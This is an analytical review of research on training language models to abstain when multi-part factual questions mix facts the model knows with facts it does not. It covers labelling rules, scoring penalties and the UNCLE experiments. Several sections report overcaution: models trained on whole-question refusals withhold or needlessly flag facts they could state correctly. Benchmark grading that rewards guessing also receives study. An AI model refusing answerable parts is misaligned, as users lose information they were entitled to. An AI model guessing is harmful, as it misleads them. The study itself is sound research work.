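# Partial knowledge and mixed answerability in multi-part factual answers

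## Known facts, unknown facts and the answerable-or-not label

A large language model answers most factual questions from its parameters, the billions of numbers set by training on a large amount of text. It reproduces some facts reliably, some only occasionally, and many not at all, and a single question can easily involve all three kinds. Suppose a user wants a short biography of a twentieth-century chemist that includes eight facts: year of birth, birthplace, university, doctoral supervisor, first employer, best-known discovery, spouse and year of death. The model can supply five of these but doesn't know the supervisor, the first employer or the spouse. Unless something prevents it, it will still produce a plausible name for each of those three.

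Each of the eight is a *part* of the question, meaning one piece of information that the question asks for. A *claim* is one separately checkable statement in the answer; papers also use the terms "atomic claim", "atomic fact" and "fragment". Parts and claims may not match one to one, since an answer can skip a part or add claims that weren't requested. A part is *known* to a given model if the model can produce the right answer when someone asks about that part alone, and *unknown* if it cannot. Both words describe only the model's output and imply nothing about belief or awareness. The chemist question has *mixed answerability* because some of its parts are known to the model and others are unknown.

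*Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, and *partial abstention* means doing so for some parts while answering the rest. *Correctness*, or precision, is the share of an answer's claims that are true. *Completeness*, or recall, is the share of the wanted facts that the answer correctly gives. An answer that fills in all eight parts but invents three of them scores five eighths on both measures. Giving the five known facts and abstaining on the other three raises correctness to 100% and leaves completeness at five eighths. A complete refusal has zero completeness, and its correctness is undefined because it makes no claims.

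Most methods for teaching models to abstain were developed for *short answers*, which are a few words long and contain one claim. A biography is a *long-form answer*, a paragraph or more with many claims. A *question-level label*, which marks a whole question as answerable or unanswerable, usually works for short-answer questions, but neither mark fits the chemist question. The label comes from a particular way of building training data, which depends on a particular way of deciding what a model knows.

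### Why a fact may be missing

An answer may omit the name of the chemist's supervisor for different reasons. The model may never have learned the name, although a university archive has it. Nobody may know the name because no record survives. Or the user may have asked for an answer based only on a pasted obituary that doesn't mention the supervisor. The sensible reply in each case is some form of "I don't know", which is probably why datasets often group these cases, but identifying which one applies takes different evidence. A historian can establish whether anyone knows the name, and a reader can check whether the obituary contains it. Only tests on the model can show whether it has learned the name, and the result may change with the next model.

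*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examines questions that nobody can answer. Yin and colleagues gathered 2,858 candidates from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable, including whether we are alone in the universe. They distinguished these from the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, which could be answered with a fuller text. Their dataset, SelfAware, also has 2,337 answerable questions. They reasoned that models plausibly have the knowledge for these because Wikipedia covers them, but GPT-4, the best model they tested, got only 42.64% right. "Answerable" in SelfAware therefore means that an answer exists, even if a model fails to give it.

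*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) pools 20 datasets into one benchmark and sorts the reasons for abstaining into six scenarios: questions with no agreed answer however much detail the user adds, questions whose context omits something necessary (such as a maths problem without its opening sentences), false premises, subjective questions, unclear intentions, and events later than the training data. None of these really covers the ordinary case, such as the chemist's missing supervisor, in which the question is clear and the fact exists but the model doesn't have it, though events later than the training data come nearest. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, using questions that all have reference answers, which the model may or may not reliably produce.

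### Asking the same question many times

Nobody can read a list of facts from a model's parameters, so researchers ask the model questions and grade its answers. A single answer is weak evidence of what the model knows, because the answer can change with the wording around the question and with the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each next word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word (greedy decoding); above zero, it samples from several.

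Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, dealt with both kinds of variation by asking each question many times. They took single-fact questions from Wikidata, a public database, and put each one to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using ten different prompts, each with four worked examples of the same sort of question. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer and sixteen more at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They then calculated the share of each question's 10 greedy answers that were right (G in the table) and the share of its 160 sampled answers that were right (S).

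| Category | Condition | Share of questions | Example, with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | G = 1 | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < G < 1 | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | G = 0 and S > 0 | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | G = 0 and S = 0 | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

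The categories are reasonably reliable. After further training on other facts, the model still got no more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, though that share rose when Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts per question. Grading was less reliable because an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. When the researchers read 100 of the rejected answers, they found that 90 were wrong. The other ten were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference.

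The counts may also help explain why a biography so easily mixes facts a model knows with facts it doesn't. Of 7,921 questions about where someone was born, 4,170 were Unknown and only 369 were HighlyKnown. Results were about as poor for questions about where someone studied, and somewhat better for questions about spouses. Of 7,890 questions about which country a place is in, only 364 were Unknown. These questions concern different people and places, so they cannot show how known and unknown facts mix for any one person, but they suggest that a model is unlikely to know either all of a person's facts or none.

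The four categories have to be reduced to two before anyone can attach a label, and the result depends largely on the cut-off. If "known" means right every time under greedy decoding, 24% of the questions count as known for PaLM 2-S. If an occasional greedy success is enough, 47% do. If any right answer among the 170 is enough, which is the rule Gekhman and colleagues adopted, the figure is 64%. In the chemist example, the model might get three of the eight facts right every time over ten tries, two of them seven or eight times, one of them once, and two never. A strict cut-off then gives three known parts, a majority rule gives five, and the most lenient cut-off gives six.

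### What fine-tuning on unknown facts does

After the initial training, developers shape a model's behaviour largely through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they adjust the parameters to make the desired answers to example questions more likely. Some of these answers will contain facts that the model does not have. Several researchers had conjectured that such examples teach a model to guess. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by keeping the fine-tuning set at 6,142 questions and varying how many were Unknown.

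The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best score on held-out questions, after five to ten passes through the data, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, apparently because the model had not yet absorbed most of them. Fifty passes were enough for it to absorb everything, and by then accuracy had dropped. A straight-line fit summarises the pattern:

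accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share of the set that is unknown and learned)

The fit explains 86% of the variation. When the fine-tuning set consisted entirely of Unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly with early stopping, but only 55.8% after fifty passes. These questions covered facts the model could state correctly before fine-tuning, and they shared no subjects or answers with the fine-tuning set.

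As a remedy, Gekhman and colleagues then took a set that was half known and half Unknown and replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". Without the replacement, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after fifty passes. With it, accuracy on the questions that the model answered stayed at 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at early stopping, so it got about 36% of all test questions right, compared with 43% without refusals. The benefit was fewer wrong answers, which fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%.

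They ran all this on one model and left long-form answers to future work. They also removed every question with more than one correct answer, about 4% of the training data, because these complicated the sorting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) still describes earlier research on the effect as mainly closed-book question answering, which uses short questions and provides no documents to consult. The evidence therefore comes from questions that have only one part.

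### How two datasets turned ignorance into refusals

Training on refusals goes back to two projects that measured a model's knowledge and recorded the results in its fine-tuning data. The basic method is to sample the model's answers, grade them, and replace the answer with a refusal wherever the model scores below a threshold.

The lightest way to label questions as known or unknown is to ask the model each one once and compare its answer with the reference, as *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) does with its training questions. Questions the model answers correctly go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. The main version of the method keeps the correct answer in both sets and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so an uncertain example trains the model to state the fact it missed and then express doubt about it. Only a variant replaces the answer in uncertain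 examples with one of 16 stock phrases of ignorance. Zhang and colleagues prefer the main version because the variant discards good answers and leaves a model that can give either an answer or its uncertainty but never both.

The method cut errors when tested with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ParaRel, a dataset of single facts such as a person's citizenship. In familiar subject areas, the model answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. A model with ordinary fine-tuning, which answers every question, got 66.5% of all the questions right.

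Another variant uses no reference answers. It asks the model each question ten times and computes the entropy of the replies, −Σ p ln p, where p is the frequency of each distinct answer. The entropy is zero if all ten replies agree and rises as they vary more. The method then marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as "unsure". Half the data is therefore marked unsure however much the model knows, and a model that repeats the same mistake ten times counts as sure. Terven and colleagues note more generally that any method that relies on agreement can miss consistent errors.

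Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built the Idk ("I don't know") dataset from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They drew ten answers to each question from the model, mainly Llama-2-7b-chat. They graded an answer as right if the reference string appeared anywhere in it, a method that had agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on this dataset. They used the share of right answers as the model's confidence and set the threshold at 1.0, so the model counts as knowing an answer only if all ten tries are right. For a known question, the training target is one of the model's own correct answers. For every other question, it is a fixed refusal that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

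Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, a fact that the model gets right nine times in ten therefore becomes a training example for refusal. The rule that Gekhman and colleagues published four months later would label the same fact known after one correct answer in 170 tries. Both rules are defensible for their purposes, since Cheng's group wanted a cautious assistant and Gekhman's wanted to be sure that "unknown" facts really were unknown. But an "unanswerable" label from one dataset does not carry over to the other. Cheng and colleagues call a high threshold conservative and a low one aggressive, and they found that the trained model refuses more often when more of its training questions are paired with a refusal.

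After training, the model either answered correctly or properly refused on up to 78.96% of the test questions. Fine-tuning alone made it too cautious, so it refused questions it could have answered. *Preference training* reduced this problem. It uses pairs of responses to the same question and makes the better one more likely than the worse, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO). Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of the dataset and sampled its answers to the other half to build the pairs. They ranked a correct answer above a refusal for known questions, and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. This method still treats each question as a whole, and the pairs don't include partial answers.

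### One mark per question in 2025 and 2026

Question-level labels are still the norm. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) write that methods for training abstention typically split whole questions into known and unknown by the accuracy of the model's responses. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses R-Tuning because of its "broad adoption". Both papers describe R-Tuning as replacing answers with "I don't know", so the variant its inventors liked less seems to have become the standard one. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a clarification step after a refusal, in which the model asks for the missing information or identifies it, but its 4,600 fine-tuning examples also treat each query as a unit.

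An and colleagues object to noise near the cut-off, where a lucky guess can be mistaken for knowledge or a formatting error for ignorance. They fit a simple classifier to the model's internal activations, keep the quarter of the questions farthest from its dividing line, and discard the rest. They also compare their method with a stricter version of R-Tuning that keeps a question only if all ten sampled answers are right or all ten are wrong. Both methods make the bins cleaner but still sort questions into only two.

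The larger change has been a move to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates answers, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that labels from pre-sampling are costly and belong to one version of one model, whereas reinforcement learning scores the answers that the model is giving at the time. Their example is TruthRL, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Terven and colleagues use an adjustable version. With a confidence threshold τ between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth

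p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

on average, so it pays to answer exactly when p exceeds τ. Acting on the rule requires *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims prove true: of all the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% are right. For a birthplace, p has an obvious meaning. For the chemist's biography somebody first has to decide what it would mean for the whole answer to be right.

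AbstentionBench also scores each item as a whole. Every item has one label for whether abstention is appropriate, and a second language model judges whether each response abstained, "yes" or "no", with 88% accuracy against human annotation. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, including detailed responses that answer only certain aspects of a prompt. A response that gives five correct facts about the chemist and admits to not knowing the other three could therefore receive the same "yes" as a bare refusal. The benchmark checks factual correctness only for responses that did not abstain.

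## What one label loses when a question has mixed parts

Giving the chemist's biography a single mark is a problem because mixed questions are common. They are rare only when questions are very short or the model can answer nearly everything. Suppose a question has n parts and the model can answer each one with probability q, independently of the others. It can answer all of them with probability qⁿ and none of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and otherwise the question is mixed. With eight parts and q = 0.7, the model can answer every part in 5.8% of cases and no part in about 0.007%, so about 94% of such questions are mixed. The table gives the mixed share for other values.

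| Chance of knowing each part | 2 parts | 4 parts | 8 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 75% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 34% | 57% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 18% |

Better models are lower in the table, but requests for more detail are further to the right. An and colleagues discard the doubtful cases with short questions, but doing so here would discard most of the data in much of this table.

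### Three labelling rules

If a mixed question gets only one label, it can count as answerable when the model can answer all of its parts, when it can answer most of them, or when it can answer at least one. The training target is then the full reference answer for an answerable question and a refusal for an unanswerable one. For eight-part questions with q = 0.7, where "most" means five or more parts, the three rules give the following results.

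| Answerable if the model knows | Share marked answerable | Unknown facts asserted, per question | Known facts withheld, per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| all parts | 5.8% | 0 | 5.1 |
| most parts | 80.6% | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| any part | 99.99% | 2.4 | 0 |

The all-parts rule trains the model to withhold facts it could have given, five of them in the chemist example. The any-part rule trains it to assert all eight facts, including the three it can only guess, and Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts lower accuracy once a model has learned them. The majority rule makes both mistakes, on different questions. When it marks a question answerable, the target contains 1.9 unknown facts on average, and when it marks one unanswerable, the refusal leaves out an average of 3.6 known facts.

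The all-parts rule is used to label both reference material and answers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of assistants whose reference material covers only some of a question, notes that an earlier scheme labels such material "insufficient". In the 2026 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the judge marks each answer correct, incorrect or an abstention. Its instructions include an example whose answer is Malia and Sasha Obama, where the reply "Malia" counts as incorrect, just like "Malia, Sasha, and Susan". If training used those marks as rewards, with −1 for an error and 0 for an abstention, a model that could give only one of the names would score higher by abstaining.

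### What models do with targets they cannot learn

The table only counts what is in the training targets. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how such targets affect a model's answers to new questions in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They varied the targets for unfamiliar examples and left the rest of the training alone. They hypothesized that when a question is familiar, fine-tuning can build on a connection between the question and its answer that is already in the model's parameters. When a question is unfamiliar, there is little to build on, but the model can still reduce its average error by learning what the targets of unfamiliar examples generally look like and producing that whatever the question is. They call this a "blind guess", and they predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it when a new question was unfamiliar.

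They tested this on Llama 2 7B, first with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were evenly divided among A, B, C and D, while in another they were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's choices approached the split used for unfamiliar questions in its training set.

The trivia experiment is closer to abstention training. Kang and colleagues called a question unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar ones increasingly said that instead. A third model was trained on just as many refusals, but they were not matched to the unfamiliar questions, and its refusals did not vary with familiarity. So refusals in the training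 data helped only where they matched what the model didn't know. For a mixed question, neither a refusal nor a full answer can do this, because each treats the known and unknown facts alike. This last step is an extrapolation, because Kang and colleagues scored familiarity for whole questions and explicitly left the "middle ground" of partial familiarity to later work.

They recognised that relabelling doesn't carry over to long answers. A suitable target would have to omit only the unfamiliar material, and such targets are expensive to collect. They instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The checker that supplied these scores was too slow to run throughout training, so they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score.

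The reward model can make the same kind of blind guess. If its training examples come from a stronger model (here GPT-3.5), many contain true facts that Llama cannot verify, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Kang and colleagues' "conservative" reward model is trained on Llama's own output, in which unfamiliar claims are mostly false, so it learns to give them low scores.

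| Share of generated facts that were true | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative version produced at least as many true facts as ordinary fine-tuning, so its percentages were not simply the result of saying less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the conservative one described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

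This is decent evidence that a model can learn from rewards attached to single facts, but it doesn't measure how much a single label loses. The ordinary model trained on full reference texts whether or not Llama knew the contents, which resembles the any-part rule, but the two approaches also differ in training method. None of the long-form models trained on whole-question refusals, and the long-form reference texts were only the first sentences of Wikipedia articles.

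### The cost of deciding once for the whole answer

A scoring rule can measure the loss by giving 1 point for each true claim, subtracting L points for each false one, and giving 0 for silence. This is Terven and colleagues' threshold rule on a different scale. A claim with probability p of being true scores (1 + L)p − L on average, so including it scores better than silence only when p is above L/(1 + L), or 0.75 when L = 3.

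The expected score for several claims is the sum of their separate values, and this is true even if the claims are not independent. Let P be the total value of the claims above the cut-off, and let N be the total expected loss from those below it. A model that chooses claim by claim makes only the good ones and scores P. One that must answer everything or refuse scores P − N or 0, whichever is larger. The difference is

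P − max(0, P − N) = min(P, N),

which is never negative. Choosing part by part therefore never does worse than choosing for the whole, at least when the probabilities are right. A model that gives 0.9 to claims that are true only half the time will make them confidently and lose a point on each when L = 3, so it would do better to refuse.

Take five claims with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. With L = 3 they are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, −1.4 and −2.2, which gives P = 2.0 and N = 3.6. Other penalties give different results:

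| Penalty L | Cut-off | Answer everything | Refuse | Choose by part | Loss from one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.35 | 0 | 3.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.6 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −11.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With L = 3, refusing is the better of the two whole-answer options, but it omits three claims that are each at least 90% likely to be true. The loss is greatest, at about 2.2 points, when L is close to 2. The cut-off is then 0.67, which is also the average probability of the five claims, so answering everything is worth no more than refusing.

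We can score the labelling rules with the same arithmetic. Suppose the model is always right about known parts and always wrong about unknown ones, and L = 3. On eight-part questions with q = 0.7, a model that follows the labels scores 0.46 per question under the all-parts rule, 0.24 under the majority rule and −1.6 under the any-part rule. The best whole-question rule, which answers when the model knows at least seven parts, scores 1.25. A model that decides separately whether to answer each part scores 5.6.

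All of this assumes that a true claim is worth the same whatever else the answer contains. That seems reasonable for a biography but is plainly wrong for directions, where one wrong turn makes the rest useless.

### Whether penalties for errors are enough

When L = 0, the cut-off is zero, so every guess is worth making. This is the central point about grading in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). They prove that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading.

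The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher if only accuracy counts.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The 2025 version proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, which the preprint misprints as 2. The 2026 version credits error penalties to earlier work, including a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, and presents stating the penalty explicitly as new. In the experiment, four models answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a check that abstains when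 two of a model's responses disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the score under a stated penalty of 1 from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

A single label works for an answer that makes one claim, but when there are several claims, whether it works depends on when the whole answer counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any response that contains one or more falsehoods as an error, though they acknowledge that for biographies it would be natural to consider degrees of error. The 2026 paper deliberately avoids the problem of responses with many vague claims by working with an abstract set of errors, and its experiments use only SimpleQA.

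The best policy for the five claims depends on the definition, but neither definition favors giving all three likely claims. Assume the claims are independent and L = 3. If full credit requires all five facts, a complete answer has only a 6% chance of earning it, so the model should refuse. If full credit requires only that nothing in the answer is false, the three likely claims together have a 77% chance of earning it and an expected score of 0.08, while the safest claim alone has an expected score of 0.8. The model should then state only that claim, because adding any other, however likely, lowers the expected score.

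WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks without binary grading, rates whole responses from 1 to 10. Its description of a 5 or 6 covers both hallucinations and missing key information, so an answer that invents the chemist's supervisor can get the same rating as one that leaves the name out.

Kalai and colleagues' mathematics allows partial abstention. In an illustration in the 2025 paper, one of the valid responses combines one person's birthday with an admission of not knowing another's. But the two parts don't get separate scores. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a single model to follow whatever target the prompt states, but it still gives each whole answer one reward, based on one probability of being correct.

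The natural extension is to apply the stated penalty to each part. Kang and colleagues' reward already had this form in 2024, since +2 and −3 correspond to L = 1.5 and a cut-off of 0.6, although their model learned the penalty from its rewards rather than from a prompt. Scoring each part and penalising errors are both necessary. If each part were marked right or wrong with no penalty, the model would still guess at all eight facts about the chemist, and a penalty on the whole answer would push it towards giving no answer or a single safe fact.

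### When facts about one subject go together

The 94% figure depends on the parts being independent, which is surely too strong an assumption for facts about one person. A model that can name a chemist's university is probably more likely than average to know her birthplace. If a model almost always knew all the parts or none of them, a single label would be enough.

The loss, min(P, N), is zero if every claim lies on the same side of the cut-off. This is always true of a question with one part, and it is also true when L = 0. Correlation between the claims reduces the loss only by making this more common. Once the five probabilities are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, any remaining correlation does not change the expected scores.

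A simple model shows how strongly the parts must be correlated before mixed questions become rare. Suppose that with probability ρ the eight parts are all known or all unknown together, and otherwise they are independent as before. Any two parts then have correlation ρ, and the share of mixed questions is 94% × (1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, 47% of questions are still mixed, and the share doesn't fall below 10% until ρ reaches about 0.9. In a smoother model, each subject has its own probability that a part is known, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation of 0.5, 52% of questions are mixed.

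The best support for the objection comes from *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024). Its method, KEEN, uses the model's internal representation of a subject to predict how accurately the model answers questions about it. Predictors trained on question answering also predict the factual accuracy of open-ended text, so a model does seem to have an overall level of knowledge about a subject. But that level is an average. We would expect a prediction of 60% for a subject on which the model knows six facts out of ten, and such a subject produces mixed questions. Popularity is a poor substitute for measuring this knowledge, with correlations of at most 0.32 for question answering and 0.36 for open-ended text.

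Research on single facts gives reasons to expect that a model will know some facts about a subject but not others. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) found that recall improved when the training data mentioned the answer more often, but not when it mentioned the subject more often. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo, an openly documented model, recalls it. A chemist's main discovery may appear in hundreds of documents and her supervisor's name in one. Models also don't necessarily learn related facts together. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, models that saw during pretraining that a robin is a bird did not become more likely to predict that robins can fly. However, the 2019 and 2023 findings come largely from older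 and much smaller models. The frequencies of facts about one person are also likely to be correlated, because more of everything is written about famous people.

A theorem by Kalai and colleagues implies that a model fresh from pretraining will get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data (for example, a date found in a single obituary). But the theorem assumes that the answers to different questions are independent, so we can't use it to estimate how strongly facts about one person are correlated.

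The gap between birthplaces and countries in Gekhman and colleagues' counts suggests that the kind of fact matters too. Familiarity with a subject may raise all the probabilities without narrowing the differences between them. One label loses no information if all eight facts are on the same side of the cut-off, as they may be for a very famous or very obscure chemist. For a chemist of moderate fame, the probability for the discovery can be well above 0.75 while the one for the supervisor is still well below it. To measure how common that is, researchers could choose the same eight facts for a thousand people of varying fame, sample the model's answers about each fact separately, and count the people whose facts all fall on one side.

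## Short-answer abstention training tested on long answers

A dataset much like this already exists, but it was built to test whether models admit ignorance inside long answers. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took more than 1,000 entities in five domains from Wikidata and wrote paired questions about each one. A long question names the parts that the answer should cover (they call them "aspects"), and a separate short question asks about each part. For the chemist, the long question would request a biography with her birthplace, supervisor, spouse and so on, and one of the short questions would ask where she was born.

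To decide what a model knows, Yang and colleagues ask it each short question five times at a temperature of 1. One right answer makes the part known, and five wrong ones make it unknown. The model then answers both kinds of question at temperature zero, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picks out the parts on which the answer expresses uncertainty and compares the rest with the reference answers. Below, a *flag* is any such expression of uncertainty about a part. Four of their measures matter most:

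- The *unknown-to-uncertain rate* is the share of unknown parts that the model flags.
- The *known-to-correct rate* is the share of known parts that it states correctly.
- *Uncertain accuracy* is the share of its flags that fall on unknown parts.
- *Expression accuracy* is the share of all parts that it handles properly, either by stating a known part correctly or by flagging an unknown one.

Suppose a model gets four of the chemist's five known facts right and the fifth wrong, flags the supervisor as uncertain, and invents an employer and a spouse. Its known-to-correct rate is 80%, its unknown-to-uncertain rate is 33% and its expression accuracy is five eighths. A model that gives all five known facts correctly but invents the other three, flagging none, has the same expression accuracy. Correct statements and justified flags count equally, so stating a part raises the expected score, compared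 with flagging it, whenever the part is more likely than not to be right. A penalty of L = 1 gives the same cut-off, which is lenient towards guessing.

### Flagging without training

Yang and colleagues first tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 with the instruction alone. All ten flagged less than 10% of the parts they didn't know, both in long answers and on short questions. In long answers, GPT-4 had the highest rate at 6.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 0.97%. The same models correctly stated 79% to 96% of the parts they knew in long answers, so their expression accuracy, which reached 75%, mostly reflects how much they knew.

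The preprint contradicts itself on which models flag more accurately. Its text credits the open models and then, a few sentences later, the closed ones. Its main table favours the open models, whose uncertain accuracy in long answers is 37% to 58%, against 8% to 32% for the closed ones. But a model that knows less will hit more unknown parts even if it places its flags at random. If k is the share of parts that a model knows, then

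expression accuracy = k × (known-to-correct rate) + (1 − k) × (unknown-to-uncertain rate),

and solving for k gives about 85% for GPT-4 and 62% for Llama-3-8B. Random flags would therefore fall on unknown parts about 15% of the time for GPT-4 and 38% of the time for Llama. The actual figures were 13.8% and 41.2%, hardly different from chance. Llama-3-70B did better, at 40% against 23%, though it flagged less than 1% of its unknown parts.

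### Training on short answers, long answers or both

The main experiment trained three versions each of two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each version went through fine-tuning and then preference training. The first was trained only on short questions, following Cheng and colleagues' method, the second only on long answers, following Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *LoGU* (2025), and the third on a mixture of 30% short and 70% long examples. Yang and colleagues kept the training sets the same size and used UNCLE only for testing. In the table, U is the unknown-to-uncertain rate, K the known-to-correct rate and E the expression accuracy, all in per cent.

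| Model and training | Short: U | Short: K | Short: E | Long: U | Long: K | Long: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 2.4 | 89.2 | 55.8 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama, short | 38.6 | 79.5 | 63.7 | 13.4 | 73.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama, mixed | 38.1 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 34.2 | 65.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama, long | 71.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 40.7 | 57.6 | 51.1 |
| Mistral, none | 3.5 | 89.7 | 53.8 | 2.2 | 78.9 | 46.9 |
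| Mistral, short | 45.8 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 10.8 | 79.5 | 47.0 |
| Mistral, mixed | 28.1 | 81.9 | 59.5 | 43.1 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| Mistral, long | 58.1 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 37.8 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

Short-answer training raised Llama's flagging of unknown parts by 36 points on short questions but by only 12 points in long answers. Ten worked examples in the prompt, without any training, did almost as well in long answers (12.5%). On short questions, the same examples made the model too cautious: it flagged 86.2% of the unknown parts but stated only 23.4% of the known ones correctly.

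Long-form training reached 40.7% in long answers, but with a large loss of correct facts. Llama knows about 62 of every 100 parts. After this training, it flags about 15 more unknown parts per 100 than before but states about 15 fewer known ones correctly, so its expression accuracy barely changes. Mistral did better, with about 15 more justified flags and about 10 fewer known parts stated correctly.

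Some of the lost facts were flagged needlessly, and we can estimate how many from uncertain accuracy. The estimates in the right-hand column below may be off by a few points because they combine rounded percentages and assume that Yang and colleagues pooled all the parts.

| Llama-3-8B | Unknown parts flagged | Known parts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No training, long answers | 1% | 1% |
| Short training, short questions | 39% | 14% |
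| Short training, long answers | 13% | 9% |
| Long training, long answers | 41% | 17% |
| Long training, short questions | 71% | 37% |

On this estimate, extra flags account for about 16 points of the 24-point fall in Llama's known-to-correct rate, and extra errors for the other 8. Yang and colleagues also report that the accuracy of definite statements in long answers fell from 58.0% to 51.5%. So the training seems to have damaged some of the model's ability to answer correctly, as well as making it more hesitant. None of the six trained versions got more than 59% of its definite statements in long answers right. With a penalty of L = 3, which requires 75% accuracy, a blank refusal would still have scored higher.

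Yang and colleagues conclude that long-form training benefits short questions, but not the other way round. The first claim is slightly overstated. After long-form training, the odds that Llama flags a short question are about 4.3 times as high for an unknown part as for a known one, compared with about 3.7 times after short-answer training. Long-form training mainly makes the model flag more of both, and whether this is a benefit depends on how serious an error is.

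The mixture had the best expression accuracy in long answers for both models, although the preprint's text places it between the other two. Llama kept nearly all of its gains on short questions from short-answer training. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues raised the share of long examples from 10% to 90%. Mistral's expression accuracy on short questions dropped by 7.82%, while its scores in long answers rose and then fell.

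### Errors in the preprint and doubtful labels

Mistral's unknown-to-uncertain rate of 10.8% in long answers after short-answer training is probably a misprint for 1.08%. In every other Mistral run, the rates imply that the model knows about 58% of the parts. With that share, the two rates in this row should give an expression accuracy of about 51%, but the table lists 47.0%. A rate of 1.08% would give 46.9%. If so, short-answer training did not increase Mistral's flagging of uncertainty in long answers, and the preprint's remark that this model shows "minimal long-form uncertainty" makes more sense.

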